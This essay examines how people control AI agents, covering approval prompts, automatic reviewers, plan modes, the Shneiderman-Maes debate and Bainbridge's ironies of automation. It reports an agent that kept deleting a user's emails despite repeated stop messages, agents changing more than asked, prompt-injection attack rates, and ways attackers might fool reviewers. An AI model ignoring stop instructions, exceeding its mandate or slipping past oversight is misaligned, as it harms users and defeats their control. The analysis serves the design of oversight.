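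OpenAI has been more cautious about defaults. The Chinese edition of its permissions guide, *权限*, recommends starting with "ask for approval" for most tasks. In the desktop app, users must turn on the automatic reviewer in settings before they can select it.

Anthropic's advice limits the case for its default. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also advises staying close or returning to manual approval when the work involves money, important files or messages in the user's name, all of which the Lisbon traveler's agent handles.

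The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he noted that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or file. A company that Anthropic hired had made 720 such attempts against Claude models with the reviewer on, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about the reviewer itself, because Anthropic's latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without it.

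Willison also doubted that any reviewer could catch malicious software that looks like a normal part of a project. He would rather contain agents by running them where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

### From approving to interrupting

If people review prompts so badly, they may control agents better by watching and stepping in. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which used two sources. The first was whole sessions from a single product, Claude Code, which people use mostly for programming. The second was 998,481 individual actions from thousands of customers of Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build on its models. The researchers could not join these actions into sessions. In the table, a turn is the time between Claude starting work and stopping.

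| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | Claude Code | About 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% at around 10 sessions; about 9% among more experienced users |
| Length of a turn | Claude Code | Median about 45 seconds; the longest 0.1% rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
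| Human interventions per session | Anthropic's staff | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 |
| Actions with some human involvement | Public API | 87% on the simplest tasks; 67% on complex ones |
| Actions that appear irreversible, such as emailing a customer | Public API | 0.8% |

The success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled during the months when staff interventions fell. This suggests people intervened less because the agent needed less help, though Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

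Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to monitoring its work and intervening when necessary. It therefore advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the same study as a sign that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears".

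The figures fit that account but don't establish it. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those turns they watched. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. Anthropic suggests that they may do harder work, which needs more input.

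The figures for complex tasks are less reassuring, because people were less involved in the tasks where an agent has the most chances to go wrong. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both the 87% and the 67% are probably too high, because Claude, which did the classifying, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. It could also have missed reviews that customers did later in their own systems.

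Agents also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Stopping this way helps a user who isn't watching, but only if the agent recognizes that it needs to ask.

The study covers one company's models up to early 2026, before Claude Code's default changed. Wu and colleagues' survey is more recent and includes other companies' agents. In that survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

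### The inbox that an agent wouldn't stop deleting

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she explained that her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version that omitted her instruction.

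The agent started deleting, and Yue sent it a series of messages, which Willison also describes. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it to explain what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. Gizmodo reported that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says she ended it by killing all the processes there.

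Accounts of the damage differ. Gizmodo wrote that Yue lost her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails. All three accounts depend on Yue's own posts.

Yue noticed the problem quickly, which is often the hard part of interrupting an agent, but she had no working control within reach. Her stop messages were more text for the model to interpret, whereas killing the processes ended the program that carried out its actions. A dependable stop button therefore has to act on the program around the model. That program also has to enforce approval. Yue's request to wait was only an instruction, like the code freeze at Replit, and compaction could not have removed an approval prompt built into the program.

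Even when a stop button works, users may press it too late. Mistral tells users there is "no guarantee" that a running action will stop, and that they should consider an action done once it has reached an outside system. One developer who lost 48,000 files to a cleanup script had less than two minutes to react.

### Whether a second model can exercise the user's control

One view of these changes is that approval prompts made people partly responsible for what the agent did without giving them real control. In Anthropic's experiment, people using the prompts stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. An automatic reviewer catches such commands more reliably, and users can focus on whether the agent is solving the right problem. The evidence supports this view for clearly dangerous commands.

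The opposing view is that companies made approval fail and then used its failure to remove people. On this view, a second model now exercises the control that Shneiderman's principle reserves for people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the controls people get are poorly designed and that oversight often demands more than people can keep up with. Yan's results partly support this, since people blocked far more when requests were few and clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help users decide where to look closely.

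Shneiderman's examples partly support using a reviewer. He approves of the lock that keeps a self-cleaning oven shut while it is hot, and nobody thinks the lock takes control away from the cook. But the lock follows a fixed rule about temperature, while a reviewer has to interpret what the user agreed to. Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes in that interpretation. Users can change some of its rules, but they can't easily predict its decisions.

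A reviewer also catches only some of the problems that lead users to step in. It looks for destructive or unauthorized actions, while the developers Wu and colleagues studied intervened mostly because the agent had misunderstood them or chosen a poor approach. If the Lisbon traveler's agent picks a permitted flight with a long layover in Madrid, a safety reviewer has no reason to block it. Only the traveler can object to the layover, and they have fewer chances to notice it if the agent rarely pauses.

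For that reason, the change of default matters more than the reviewer's accuracy alone suggests. The experienced users in Anthropic's study had turned off approval prompts themselves, often after watching the agent work for many sessions, and they interrupted it more than beginners did. Since August, new users on most plans have started without those prompts. We can't tell from the February study whether they will learn when to interrupt.

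## Controlling the plan instead of each step

People who don't want to approve each action can decide beforehand what an agent should achieve and how. Shneiderman's latest proposal works this way. He presented it in March 2026 at CHIIR, a conference on how people search for information. CHIIR 2026's *Keynote Speakers* lists the talk as "Supertools for Taking Control of Search".

### Shneiderman's control panels

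In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, a message to his mailing list, Shneiderman (2026) describes a program in which users would type a request in ordinary language and see a panel of buttons, menus, checkboxes and sliders beside it. The panel would remind them of other possibilities. They would then refine the request by rewording it or by choosing from further panels suited to their needs. AI would set the defaults, adjust them to the context and make recommendations.

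The proposal relies on an old principle of interface design, that people recognize an option more easily than they recall it. Shneiderman counts 25 built-in styles in ChatGPT, but most users don't know about them and so are unlikely to ask for one. His redesign would put goals, styles, tones and formats on the screen. Such a panel might have helped the participant who asked an agent for slides about bats and got pictures with hardly any text. A menu with "mostly pictures" and "full notes" would have prompted them to choose before the agent started.

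His other examples are shopping on Amazon and booking restaurants, flights and hotels online. These are short tasks in which the user makes a few choices and soon sees the result. The designers also know the choices in advance, since every flight, for example, has a date, a price and a number of stops. After the talk Ryen White, a Microsoft researcher who had helped organize the conference, wrote to Shneiderman that he found questions of control especially interesting now that AI can take on long, complex tasks, but none of Shneiderman's examples is a task of that kind.

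### Prototypes that turn requests into controls

Researchers have become more interested in combining agents with direct manipulation since Shneiderman's debates with Pattie Maes in 1997. In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) proposed a workshop on doing so and argued that better algorithms alone won't make language models' output predictable. Several prototypes followed in 2026.

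Malleable Prompting turns phrases in a user's prompt into controls. Suppose the user asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs comparing the price and hardware of two phones. The program makes "funny" a slider, the number of paragraphs a counter, and "price" and "hardware" drop-down menus. Moving the slider changes the model's probabilities for each next word, and the program can highlight the passages a control has affected. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which 12 people matched target preferences more precisely with the program than with prompts alone, and found it easier to control.

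*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) looks for preferences that users haven't mentioned. It has a model write several versions of the same text, finds the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most between them, and offers up to three of these as labeled sliders. In a study of 16 people, participants reported less effort and frustration with the sliders than with ordinary prompting, and felt about as successful. Fifteen disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. This supports Shneiderman's case for recognition, although people may be poor judges of what they would have thought of. The sliders took about 15 seconds to change a draft, so they lack the immediate response of direct manipulation.

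Both prototypes control only the text a model generates. ABRA comes closer to controlling an agent's work. Its agents present their work as tables, diagrams and text on a shared canvas, and define what the user's edits mean for the task. Drawing a line between two boxes could make one job depend on another in a project plan, or record a friendship in a social network. In a demonstration about the soccer World Cup, a user shortened "Forward" to "FW" in one cell of a table, and the agent proposed making the same change throughout the column. An agent also rejected a line that contradicted the tournament's structure.

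Kim and Kim (2026), in *ABRA*, tested four language models on 111 cases, three times each, but have not yet run a study with users. The models updated their own canvases without structural errors in 98% to 100% of runs. They were less dependable at using actions that another agent had defined, with success rates from 67% to 100%. The manipulations in the demonstration change shared documents, not bookings or bank accounts. ABRA also gives up some of the consistency that Shneiderman wants, because the same gesture can mean something different in the next task. Users can look up the meaning, but they may not think to before dragging something.

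The closest test on a purchase used MAESTRO, a chatbot for booking movie tickets that adapts its buttons and menus to what the user has said. Someone who wants an IMAX screen nearby sees only theaters that have one, sorted by distance. If the user's wishes conflict with the remaining options, the chatbot suggests an earlier choice to reconsider. In *MAESTRO*, Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026) found that 33 participants had fewer unmet requirements with this chatbot than with one that only gave advice in text, but they were not significantly faster or more successful at completing the task. Booking a ticket has six fixed stages, so the designers could prepare controls for each.

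### A panel for a task that lasts hours

Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange a two-day meeting in Lisbon for 40 people. The agent has to compare venues, write to hotels, book flights and collect dietary requirements. A panel could offer choices of dates, budget and part of town, but it couldn't offer every choice, because some questions arise only during the work, such as what to do if the best venue doesn't allow outside caterers.

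The panel could instead set limits for the whole job. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen suggests that an agent should ask its questions before a long run and then present a "run contract". According to Nielsen, in *Intent by Discovery*, the contract should give the expected time, a cost cap, a definition of "done" and firm boundaries. For the meeting, it might read:

- Time: finish by Thursday evening.
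- Cost: spend up to $30,000 on bookings and $50 on running the agent.
- Done: the venue and all the rooms are confirmed, and every guest has an itinerary.
- Boundaries: write to venues, hotels and guests, but to nobody else.

The program around the model can enforce the spending limits and the list of recipients. A user could set all of this in a minute with the kind of panel Shneiderman proposes. But the contract leaves most of the work unspecified, so an agent could follow it and still choose a dreary venue an hour from the airport.

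With a plan, users can control more of the work without being asked about every action. Nielsen expects direct manipulation to shift to the plan, with people reordering an itinerary or dragging a task from "later" to "now" instead of operating each website themselves.

### How shared planning works

Microsoft built its research system Magentic-UI partly to study this idea. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a process with six steps:

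1. The user types a task. If it is unclear, the agent asks a question.
2. The agent drafts a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, and can search the web while doing so.
3. The user edits the steps directly or asks for changes in the chat, then accepts the plan. The agent doesn't start before that.
4. The agent carries out the steps while a progress bar shows how far it has got. The user can pause it, change later steps or take over the browser.
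5. The agent stops for approval before actions that its developers have marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. For less clear cases, such as clicking a button, another model decides whether the user needs to approve.
6. If the agent finds that the plan no longer works, it drafts a new one and asks the user to accept it.

Users can spot a poor method in a plan even when their request was clear. An agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might plan to search Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own store sells the official charger can correct that step before the agent starts searching. An approval prompt at checkout could also prevent the wrong purchase, but only after the agent had wasted work on the search.

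Mozannar and colleagues measured the effect on success by having a language model play the user on 162 tasks from GAIA, the test of general assistants. The simulated user commented on plans and answered requests for help. One version ran on a stronger model than the agent did. The other ran on the same model as the agent but had notes that included a human-written solution.

| Who took part | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
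|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | None |
| Agent and a simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Agent and a simulated user with notes on the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The gains are large for so few interruptions, and the researchers regard them as a lower bound because real users can step in at any time. But few real users have a written solution to the task they delegate. The simulated user with notes also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent gave none. Those answers could account for most of the 21.6-point gain, so the test is weak evidence of how much the planning itself helped. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and today's models need less help with such tasks.

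Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for the same pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe. Seven edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a personal preference. Four said the agent followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't incorporated their changes.

### Plan modes in coding agents and Excel

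Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the project and drafts a plan for the programmer to review before it changes any code. *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes the same feature in the coding agent from Snowflake, a data company. In Claude Code, programmers have to select plan mode themselves, because new sessions on most subscription plans start with the automatic reviewer.

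Plan mode protects the project only if the agent can't change anything while planning. The programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's version in *what is plan mode* (2025) and found that the model still had its tools for writing files and got repeated reminders that it was in read-only mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now states that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan. When Microsoft researchers were building a plan mode for Excel, a single agent with instructions for both planning and execution sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning, so they gave the planning to a separate agent with no editing tools.

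*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared an Excel agent that plans first with one that starts work immediately. The planning agent asks questions and then proposes at most seven one-sentence steps. Users can edit the steps or have the agent carry out only some of them. The 24 participants liked the planning agent better and made fewer corrections afterwards, but their finished workbooks were about equally good with either agent. Planning apparently moved the users' effort to an earlier stage.

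Programmers don't always read plans carefully. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to inspect the code later. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line, which is a sensible way to divide the effort. Another said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved half an hour. Approval fatigue affects plans too, since a third practitioner said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

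People may still judge plans more critically than single actions. Felder and colleagues cite a company's trial of a system called HULA, in which engineers approved 82% of the plans. Claude Code users approve permission prompts at a higher rate. The comparison is loose, because a larger share of the plans may have deserved rejection.

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to direct the reader's attention. It displays the agent's assumptions and decisions separately, and lets developers comment on each one and add tests that the finished software must pass. In a study with 16 developers, participants reported more control with Waypoint than with the plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. They also commented more on what the software should do and how to verify it, but reviewing took longer.

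Reading a plan carefully can't reveal a fact that neither the agent nor the reader knows. One interviewee described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction, which another team had recorded deep in its wiki. A good plan also doesn't guarantee good work. Felder and colleagues cite research covering 16,991 runs of programming agents, in which suitable plans improved the results and poor plans were worse than none. However, the agents often departed from the plans they were given.

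### When the plan goes out of date

The main objection to controlling agents through plans is that an agent writes its plan when it knows least about the task. In Lisbon, the agent may discover that the chosen hotel has only 25 free rooms and split the group between two hotels. It then has to hire a bus, which delays the start on the first morning. Each change is reasonable, but the company never approved a bus or a late start. As the agent learns more and adjusts the plan, the company has approved less of what it does.

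Long tasks make this much worse. If each step has a 10% chance of revealing something that changes the rest of the plan, a ten-step plan reaches its last step unchanged 39% of the time (0.9⁹), and a 30-step plan 5% of the time.

A vaguer plan is less likely to need changing as the agent works. "Find a hotel" stays accurate whatever the agent discovers, but it also lets the agent choose almost any hotel. Magentic-UI's plans had a median of two steps on three of Mozannar and colleagues' four benchmarks, so accepting one left many decisions to the agent.

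The agent could ask for consent again whenever the plan changes, as Magentic-UI does. This keeps the approval current, but it could bring back many of the interruptions that planning was supposed to remove. On a set of 53 browser puzzles, Magentic-UI changed its plan in about half the tasks. Three of the 12 people in the user study found it excessive to request a change and then approve the revised plan. The agent also has to recognize that a change matters, because it won't ask about the second hotel if it treats it as a detail.

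Asking again only when a change affects the run contract would reduce the interruptions. The program can check whether a booking would take the total above $30,000, however much the plan has changed. But it can't determine whether a hotel across the river is still convenient. For questions like that, the company has to rely on the agent's judgment or review the new plan.

Another answer is to combine planning and execution. In Cocoa, a system for scientific researchers (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent plan and carry out steps in the same document. Users can assign steps to themselves or the agent and revise later steps after seeing earlier results. The plan stays current because the user keeps working on it, so this approach suits a literature review better than a job the user wants finished overnight.

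### Discovering the goal along the way

The agent's knowledge can change during a task, and so can the user's wishes. Nielsen argues that people often don't know what they want at the start and find out by reacting to alternatives. The Lisbon traveler may insist on a direct flight until they see that it costs $300 more than one with a stop in Madrid. Ten of the 12 people who used Magentic-UI changed part of the plan while the agent was working. This fits Nielsen's view, although some changes may have been responses to the agent's errors.

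If Nielsen is right, a detailed plan approved at the start can commit users to a goal they would have dropped later. This is more likely when an agent runs unattended for hours, because users see nothing that could change their minds. He recommends that agents show partial results and short summaries of their conclusions so far. When users return, the agent should remind them of the original request and the main decisions since then. If users stop the agent, it should list the work they can reuse. Nielsen gives no measurements of how well these design proposals work.

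Excel's plan mode already offers a simple way to do some of this. Kumar and colleagues describe a user making a household budget who runs only the first four steps, checks that the spreadsheet is going in the right direction, and then has the agent continue. A half-finished budget is easy to judge, but complex software may not work until all its parts are in place. With the Lisbon meeting, the company would lose little if the agent stopped after comparing venues, but once the agent had booked one, the company might lose the deposit if it changed its mind.

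## Whether high automation and high human control can coexist

Shneiderman's central claim is that designers can give people more automation without taking away control. Phone cameras and elevators provide both. But a photographer makes only a few choices about each picture, while an agent may make hundreds during a long task.

### The attention argument

The case against Shneiderman's claim on long tasks has three premises and a conclusion:

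1. Controlling a system takes attention.
2. A person's attention is limited.
3. A long, open-ended task contains more consequential choices than a person can attend to.
4. So beyond some length, handing more of the task to a machine leaves the person with less control over it.

People may lose track of what a group of agents is doing even if each agent is easy to understand. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats supervising continuously running agents as a problem of dividing scarce attention among them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails. In the talk *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, an Anthropic researcher points out that an organization of specialized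 agents could be very hard to follow.

People can exercise some control in advance, so control doesn't always require attention in the moment. The lock on a self-cleaning oven works while the cook is in another room, and a $600 limit on a payment card works while the Lisbon traveler is asleep. But like a run contract, such rules cover only what software can check.

People have limited attention, but some designs let them supervise more with it. In Shneiderman's preferred design for hospital pain relief, one control center monitors hundreds of devices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes similar ideas for agents. Microsoft argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or return control to someone who changes the action or adds missing information.

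These methods save attention, but they also make people depend on whatever chooses and summarizes the actions. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers out with requests or by presenting harmful actions in harmless-looking summaries.

The remaining premise, about the number of consequential choices, depends on what counts as consequential. Most of an agent's actions just open a page or read a file. If only a few have lasting effects, one person may be able to consider them all.

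### Reviewing 400 actions

Suppose an agent takes 400 actions on a task and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing all of them would take 100 minutes. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. At that rate, a person who reviewed only the irreversible actions would judge about three, which would take less than a minute.

Software has to find those three actions, and it will make mistakes. In the last row of the table, the software is assumed to miss one irreversible action in ten and wrongly flag 2% of the other actions.

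| Method | Decisions per run | Time | Irreversible actions that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 400 | 100 minutes | None |
| Review irreversible actions, with perfect sorting | 3.2 | 48 seconds | None |
| Review flagged actions, with imperfect sorting | 10.8 | 2.7 minutes | 0.32 per run, or about one every three runs |

On these figures, one person can easily attend to the irreversible actions in a long task, but larger workloads would still exceed what one person can cover. In 100 minutes, the person could cover 400 actions without sorting, about 15,000 with imperfect sorting, and 50,000 with perfect sorting. A company that ran 40 such agents a day would already exceed the limit for imperfect sorting.

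All the numbers except the 0.8% are assumptions, and the 0.8% may not hold for a particular task. An agent that organizes a meeting for 40 people might send 40 invitations and book 40 flights. If all 80 actions were hard to reverse, reviewing them at 15 seconds each would take 20 minutes. Fifteen seconds may also be too short to judge a booking that depends on the previous 300 actions.

The example also leaves out choices that are reversible but important. The company could cancel a booking at an inconvenient hotel, but only if someone notices the problem before the cancellation deadline.

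People can be asked about an action and still miss the error. In Anthropic's approval experiment, developers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If reviewers did no better here, they would stop about 12% of dangerous irreversible actions with the imperfect sorting, and only 13.6% with perfect sorting. Improving reviewers' judgment of the requests they see would therefore help much more than finding the few actions the sorting misses.

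### Shneiderman and Maes in 1997

Pattie Maes argued that even if people do lose some control, they may not mind. She took this position in two public debates with Shneiderman at conferences in January and March 1997. The magazine *interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997).

Shneiderman argued largely by demonstration. One of his programs plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart showed at a glance that many decisions had taken longer. It also contained odd lines that his team first took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed groups of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such a picture.

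Maes began with an argument similar to the attention argument. She said that people had more and more to keep track of, and that anyone with too much work eventually has to delegate. One of her group's agents, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A user could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, take up to two months, and lower the price only near the end. These instructions resemble the run contract that Nielsen now proposes for longer tasks.

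Her best-known example was a car. Even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she wouldn't fix it herself. She would tell a mechanic what to repair without knowing exactly how they would do it. She didn't mind giving up control over the details if the job was "done in a more-or-less satisfactory way" and delegating it saved her a lot of time.

The comparison is persuasive because the car's owner keeps the decisions that matter to her, such as whether to have the repair and which garage to use. But she has protections that an agent's user may lack. A mechanic has training, can quote a price before starting, and may have to pay for any damage. Repairing the car also doesn't give the mechanic access to her email.

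When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes replied that she had focused on problems where mistakes would do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. Suggesting the wrong web page did no great harm, but an agent that can delete a company's database needs more justification than her argument provides.

Shneiderman conceded "half a point" about software that adapts to its users. He accepted that it could be useful beneath an interface that stayed predictable. A computer decides where on a disk to store a file, but the user can always get the file back. A car engine adjusts itself to the temperature and the fuel mixture, but the driver only has to press the pedal.

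This concession covers much of what agents do. The traveler doesn't care which search page an agent opens first. But the agent also decides whether to accept a stop in Madrid, which changes the trip, whereas engine software never chooses the destination. An agent may have to decide for itself which of its choices the traveler would want to know about.

The line between hidden adjustments and visible results can be unclear even in a camera. Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Most of the photographs Alan Wexelblat took with it during the debate were out of focus because it had focused on a poster in the background. Shneiderman later suggested that he, Wexelblat and the manufacturer might each bear part of the responsibility. He had not explained how to use the camera, and the camera's design had not given Wexelblat enough feedback.

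By the end, Shneiderman and Maes agreed on much. Maes regarded agents as a complement to direct manipulation, and said that users must understand what an agent does and never feel out of control. Shneiderman said he could have written her slide himself. In her closing remarks, Maes added that users must be able to bypass an agent, which Shneiderman's emphasis on control would also require.

### What Maes thinks now

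Maes still likes the idea of agents but has become very critical of how companies build them. In early 2025 she told Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, that "extremely naive" engineers were paying too little attention to how people interact with these systems. She thought their recklessness could cause another AI winter, a period when interest and investment in AI collapse. She also complained that misplaced confidence leads people to trust answers they shouldn't.

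She also seems more worried about lost skills. In 1997 she accepted that people who never fix their cars won't learn how, and saw no problem as long as they could call a mechanic. In the Masters of Scale podcast episode *What humans get (and don’t get) from AI*, she complains that students delegate their thinking to AI and hand in great homework without learning anything. The two opinions are compatible, since few people need to repair engines but everyone needs to think. However, they limit the car analogy, because a car owner can rely on a mechanic's judgment, while a person supervising an agent needs enough judgment to notice when the agent is wrong.

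Her current aim is close to Shneiderman's. In MIT Media Lab's *Mr. Maeda's Cozy AI Kitchen*, she says AI research should create tools that help people make better decisions, instead of machines that replace them.

### Three claims in "it is only a tool"

People who call an agent "only a tool" may mean any of three things:

- Machines have no intentions.
- People remain responsible for what machines do.
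- The interface gives the user control.

In an exchange with the information scientist Chirag Shah before his March 2026 conference talk, Shneiderman wrote that people have goals and intentions while any computing machine "is just a tool (or a supertool)". He blamed the word "agent" for making computers seem human.

Shah agreed about what machines are, but thought that the phrase "just a tool" might understate what is at stake in practice. He argued that AI systems, unlike hammers, change what users believe they know, reduce their motivation to learn, and make it unclear who deserves credit and who is accountable. These effects arise, he said, because people deploy AI systems as if they had agency. He liked the word "supertool" and wished he had used it. He also suggested a competition to design a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than an empty prompt box.

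Shah's reply is convincing within its limits, because a product can have unintended effects on its users. It also suggests that researchers could better settle the argument by measuring what people learn or control with a given interface, since deciding whether the software is a tool wouldn't show this.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that users can lack control of a machine even when it has no intentions and people are responsible for it. The plane's flight-control software had no intentions, and people at Boeing were responsible for its design, but the pilots had no training in overriding it. In a less serious case, Summer Yue chose to connect OpenClaw to her inbox but couldn't use her phone to stop it from deleting emails.

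People can also control something that has intentions, as an employer does when directing an assistant. We can therefore infer little about how much control a user has from whether the agent has intentions. Shneiderman has to support his claim about control separately, with evidence about interfaces.

Responsibility is harder to separate from control, because it seems unfair to blame users for actions they could neither foresee nor stop. In the 1997 debate, Shneiderman insisted that either programmers or operators cause computer failures. The less control an interface gives its operator, the more responsibility the company that built it should bear. Maes said people should take responsibility for their agents, which is more reasonable if people can understand those agents and intervene.

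Supporters of human-centered AI also disagree about the word "tool". Xu (2026), in the introductory handbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, describes AI systems as both tools and possible collaborators, but still wants people to keep ultimate authority. Xu contrasts older automation such as elevators and washing machines, whose output is predictable, with AI systems whose output is uncertain. Several of Shneiderman's favorite examples are also older automation, so they are weaker evidence that people can control an agent.

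### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what happens when people stop operating a machine and start supervising it, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The supervisor's contribution may then become more important, while the job becomes harder to do well.

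One problem is vigilance. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee their attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

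Operators can also lose their skills. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner keeps overshooting. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner when they take over. They are probably taking over because something has gone wrong, and the work then requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that supervisors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would never have the chance to learn. The same could happen to programmers who have always used agents.

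Supervisors also need to know what has been happening. Some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. A person whom an agent interrupts at action 300 has to catch up in a similar way, or decide with little idea of what led to the interruption.

A company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. A user is in the same position when an agent writes code the user couldn't have written.

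Unlike a plane in midair, an agent can usually stop and wait while its user works out what is happening. This gives agents an advantage over the systems that worried Bainbridge most, because she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. An agent that pauses and explains the situation gives its user a better chance of solving the problem than a cockpit alarm gives a pilot, as long as it pauses before doing damage.

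*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's ideas to agents and argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It mentions experienced developers who became distant from the code they had to review. But much of its evidence about lost skills comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation, so it doesn't establish how quickly people lose the ability to supervise agents. The paper recommends that companies rotate reviewers, train them to recognize fatigue and add pauses that make people think.

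Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She also thought automatic systems should fail obviously. Where people had to monitor the details, she thought the systems should make decisions at a speed and by methods people could follow. She opposed making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. A programmer could follow her advice by writing some code without an agent each week. But practice takes time, and agents that work slowly enough for people to follow would save less time.

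In his 2020 paper, Shneiderman cites Bainbridge as one of the critics of autonomy. He also acknowledges that lost skills and the difficulty of staying vigilant when people act less often remain hard problems. These problems affect his preferred designs too. A supertool that works well rarely needs correcting, so its user gets little practice at correcting it and may become less able to do so over the years, even if the controls remain available.

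### Levels of autonomy for agents

Shneiderman rejected the 1978 scale on which more automation always meant less human control. Researchers have since produced similar scales for agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role. The table applies these levels to the Lisbon trip.

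| Level | User's role | What happens | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The traveler plans the trip and asks the agent to compare fares | Makes the plans and decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | The traveler chooses a flight while the agent works on the hotel | Edits the plan and can take over the agent's work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks whether a stop in Madrid is acceptable | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
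| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses a flight and asks the traveler to confirm the payment | Approves or refuses certain actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books everything, and the traveler can read its log | Can only shut the agent down |

There are several competing scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers one that describes the machine's role, so "consultant" means the AI instead of the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' levels to help organizations assess the risks of their own agents.

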